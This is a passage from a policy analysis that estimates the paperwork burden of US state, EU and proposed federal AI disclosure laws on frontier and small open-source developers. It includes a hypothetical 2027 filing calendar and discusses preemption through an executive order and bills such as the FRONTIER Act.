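The UK government's March 2026 economic assessment of the options for copyright and AI puts no monetary value on their costs or benefits and names no preferred option, because the evidence and the international context are changing quickly. One option combines disclosure with a duty to license every work. The government warns that high licensing costs could lead some foreign developers to delay products in the UK or leave. Licensing would account for much of that option's cost, so even an estimate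 of the total would not show how much disclosure costs.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it does not show what a training-data summary or a safety framework would cost.

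CCIA's *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025), written for the British debate, makes a more useful distinction between the fixed cost of developing a model and the extra cost that each jurisdiction adds. The association says economists could in principle measure both. A regulator could start by asking developers that have already published EU summaries how many hours the summaries took and how many of those hours went on finding old records.

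### A filing calendar for 2027

Suppose a frontier company had revenue of $600 million in 2026, which took it past the states' $500 million threshold for the first time. It operates in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the EU's safety chapter. In March 2027 it releases one new frontier model, and over the summer it trains the model slightly further.

A 20-person team releases a much smaller general-purpose model in the same month and also trains it further over the summer. The model is free and open source, and the team earns its money by selling optional services in the EU and California.

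| Date in 2027 | Document | Recipient | Frontier company | Open-source team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Safety framework | Public, under California and New York law; AI Office | 3 | 0 |
| January | Registration, with a statement of ownership | New York and Illinois | 2 | 0 |
| March | Transparency report | Public, under all three state laws | 3 | 0 |
| March | Training-data documentation under AB 2013 | Public | 1 | 1 |
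| March | EU training-data summary | Public | 1 | 1 |
| March | EU technical documentation | Businesses that build on the model; authorities on request | 1 | 0 |
| March | Model Report | AI Office | 1 | 0 |
| March, June, September, December | Summary of risks from internal use | All three states | 12 | 0 |
| September | Updated EU training-data summary | Public | 1 | 1 |
| September | Updated Model Report | AI Office | 1 | 0 |
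| **Total** | | | **26** | **3** |

The table counts a document once for each legal duty it meets. It leaves out incident reports, one-off notices and internal policies. The exact dates are partly assumptions, because a developer can arrange a different schedule for the summaries of internal risk.

The frontier company must provide 26 documents but has to write only 13 different texts, because the other 13 are copies or adaptations. Producing those 13 takes 26 hours a year if each takes two hours, and 520 hours if every authority insists on its own format and each takes a 40-hour week. In 2028 Illinois will add its own framework requirement and the annual audit, and the audit will probably cost more than all the copying.

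The small team must produce three documents. If each takes one person a week, the total is 120 hours, or about 0.3% of the team's 36,000 working hours a year. If each takes four weeks, the share is 1.3%. A team that charged for its model could lose the EU's open-source exemption and have to produce the technical documentation as well.

### The objection from small companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, argues that disclosure mandates favour their largest competitors. Perault's *AI Model Facts* makes the firm's case. A company that faces penalties for an inaccurate disclosure has to collect the facts and have someone check them. Large companies may have thousands of lawyers and a policy team that negotiates with regulators, but a start-up may have no lawyers, so the work falls to people who would otherwise be building the product. If one state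 requires safety data, another copyright information and a third warning labels, the start-up has to learn three sets of rules. The cost could drive small companies out and leave the market more concentrated, which would also hurt customers.

The argument about fixed costs is sound, though Perault gives no estimate of their size. A document that takes 40 hours uses a much larger share of staff time on a 20-person team than at a company with thousands of employees. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million is five times the annual revenue of a team that earns €3 million. Officials are very unlikely to impose it on an honest team, but a cautious founder may still pay a lawyer to check the form.

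The objection is much weaker against the frontier laws. Companies below the revenue threshold are exempt from the most demanding duties, and most start-ups never train a frontier model. California requires the few that do to publish a transparency report covering seven basic facts.

AB 2013 is a better target for limiting compliance costs, because it doesn't exempt small companies. A start-up could answer the twelve items briefly, as OpenAI did. But it would first have to decide whether a brief answer is legal, which is hard without a lawyer or guidance from the state. A sample summary would therefore help small companies most.

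The EU asks less of small companies, and several small teams earned good grades, which shows that such teams can complete the form. But the grades don't measure how long the work took, and they exclude teams that gave up or left the market. The successful teams also tended to use open data with good records. A start-up that bought a poorly documented dataset might need far longer, though partly because of its own bad record-keeping.

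### A short label for every model

Perault's alternative is a brief fact sheet called AI Model Facts, which could include:

- the date at which the model's training data ends
- the release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service and similar policies
- results on standard benchmarks, if these are well established and easy to run

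Developers of base models would publish the sheet with each new model and correct it if they learned of a material change or error. A start-up that adapts another developer's model would not have to describe how that developer trained it. Any disclosure the start-up did have to make would cover only facts it knows, such as its own benchmark results.

This would help some product users at very little cost. A company that builds a medical chatbot would learn from the first item whether the model could have information about a drug approved last month. But standard benchmark results could mislead buyers where bad products also score well, as some did in the experiment with simulated AI systems.

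Perault's label would give copyright holders almost no help, since it shows when the training data ends but not where any of it came from. It also leaves out dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The label suits a small company whose model poses no unusual risk, but it would be a poor substitute for the documents that large frontier developers must provide. California's frontier law already makes roughly this distinction, since two of the seven facts it requires from smaller developers, the release date and the languages, are also on Perault's list.

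### Reducing duplication

States can avoid some duplication by copying one another's laws, as California, New York and Illinois have largely done. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill used the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and the same 15-day deadline for incident reports. The bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Copying lets a developer write one document for all of these states, but each state can later amend its law separately. Developers already have to account for differences, such as Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries and New York's requirement for a framework "in detail".

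A state could also accept a document filed elsewhere. If the three states accepted one another's filings, the frontier company's total would fall from 26 to 14, mainly because it would send four summaries of internal risk instead of twelve. It would still write the same 13 texts, so it would mostly save administrative work. The states would need a secure way to share confidential reports. Each would also have to keep the right to ask follow-up questions, because otherwise it would have to accept any vague summary that satisfied the least demanding state.

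A single federal standard could remove the differences between state laws. At a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some to withdraw services from difficult states. His examples included laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Such conflicts are worse than duplicated requirements because companies cannot resolve them with extra paperwork. This example comes from online safety law, where states differ much more than they do on frontier AI.

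A weak federal standard could replace good state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, objected to a proposal to bar state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

### The 2025 executive order

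Preemption means federal law overriding state law. President Trump tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress through an executive order signed on 11 December 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

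The part of the order most relevant to disclosure directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). The next day, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). A year later, Broadband Breakfast's account of the main preemption efforts included no such standard.

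The FCC would also have to show that it has authority over AI developers. In response to an earlier FCC inquiry, twenty-three attorneys general argued that the state AI laws they listed have nothing to do with limiting telecommunications networks.

The order also required a statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which released a draft for comment in July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the draft concerns state laws that require developers to alter truthful outputs. A duty to publish a list of datasets doesn't change a model's outputs, so the statement would be a weak basis for challenging most disclosure laws. EPIC disputes that the agency can override state law at all.

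### The federal bills

Congress has clearer authority to set a national standard. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office confirmed it would apply to AB 2013. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

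In July the two sponsors put the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that it would require much the same documents as the state laws, including a framework, an annual audit, transparency reports and incident reports. Unlike the state laws, it would require a developer to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, so a developer would file each report only once.

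The bill also defines a large frontier developer differently from the states, as one that has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A start-up with revenue of $60 million that has spent $3 billion would have to publish a framework under the bill, but the states would exempt it. If its revenue were $40 million, neither the bill nor the states would require a framework. The regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

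The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. It would not have required a training-data summary, but it would have left AB 2013 in place because that law is not about catastrophic risk. In November, Trahan replaced the ban with a "floor", which would let more protective state laws stand. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

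*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares FRONTIER with two stronger proposals that followed it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model. That would change the incentive to disclose, because a developer that gave the regulator too little evidence would presumably have to delay the release. Independent organisations would assess the models, as they would assess those of the largest developers under FRONTIER.

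The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would require frameworks and incident reports and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, so the government would rely much less on what developers write about themselves. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

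None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That lets states keep experimenting, but developers might have to make a federal filing as well as the state ones. Somebody would also have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose a federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident but covered thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter but doesn't apply to such thefts. Until a court decided which law was more protective, a careful developer would obey both. Congress could prevent much of this by comparing laws one duty at a time and having the federal regulator publish a list of the state duties that survive.

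None of these bills is law, and most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start. Developers should therefore expect to file under the state and EU rules throughout 2027.
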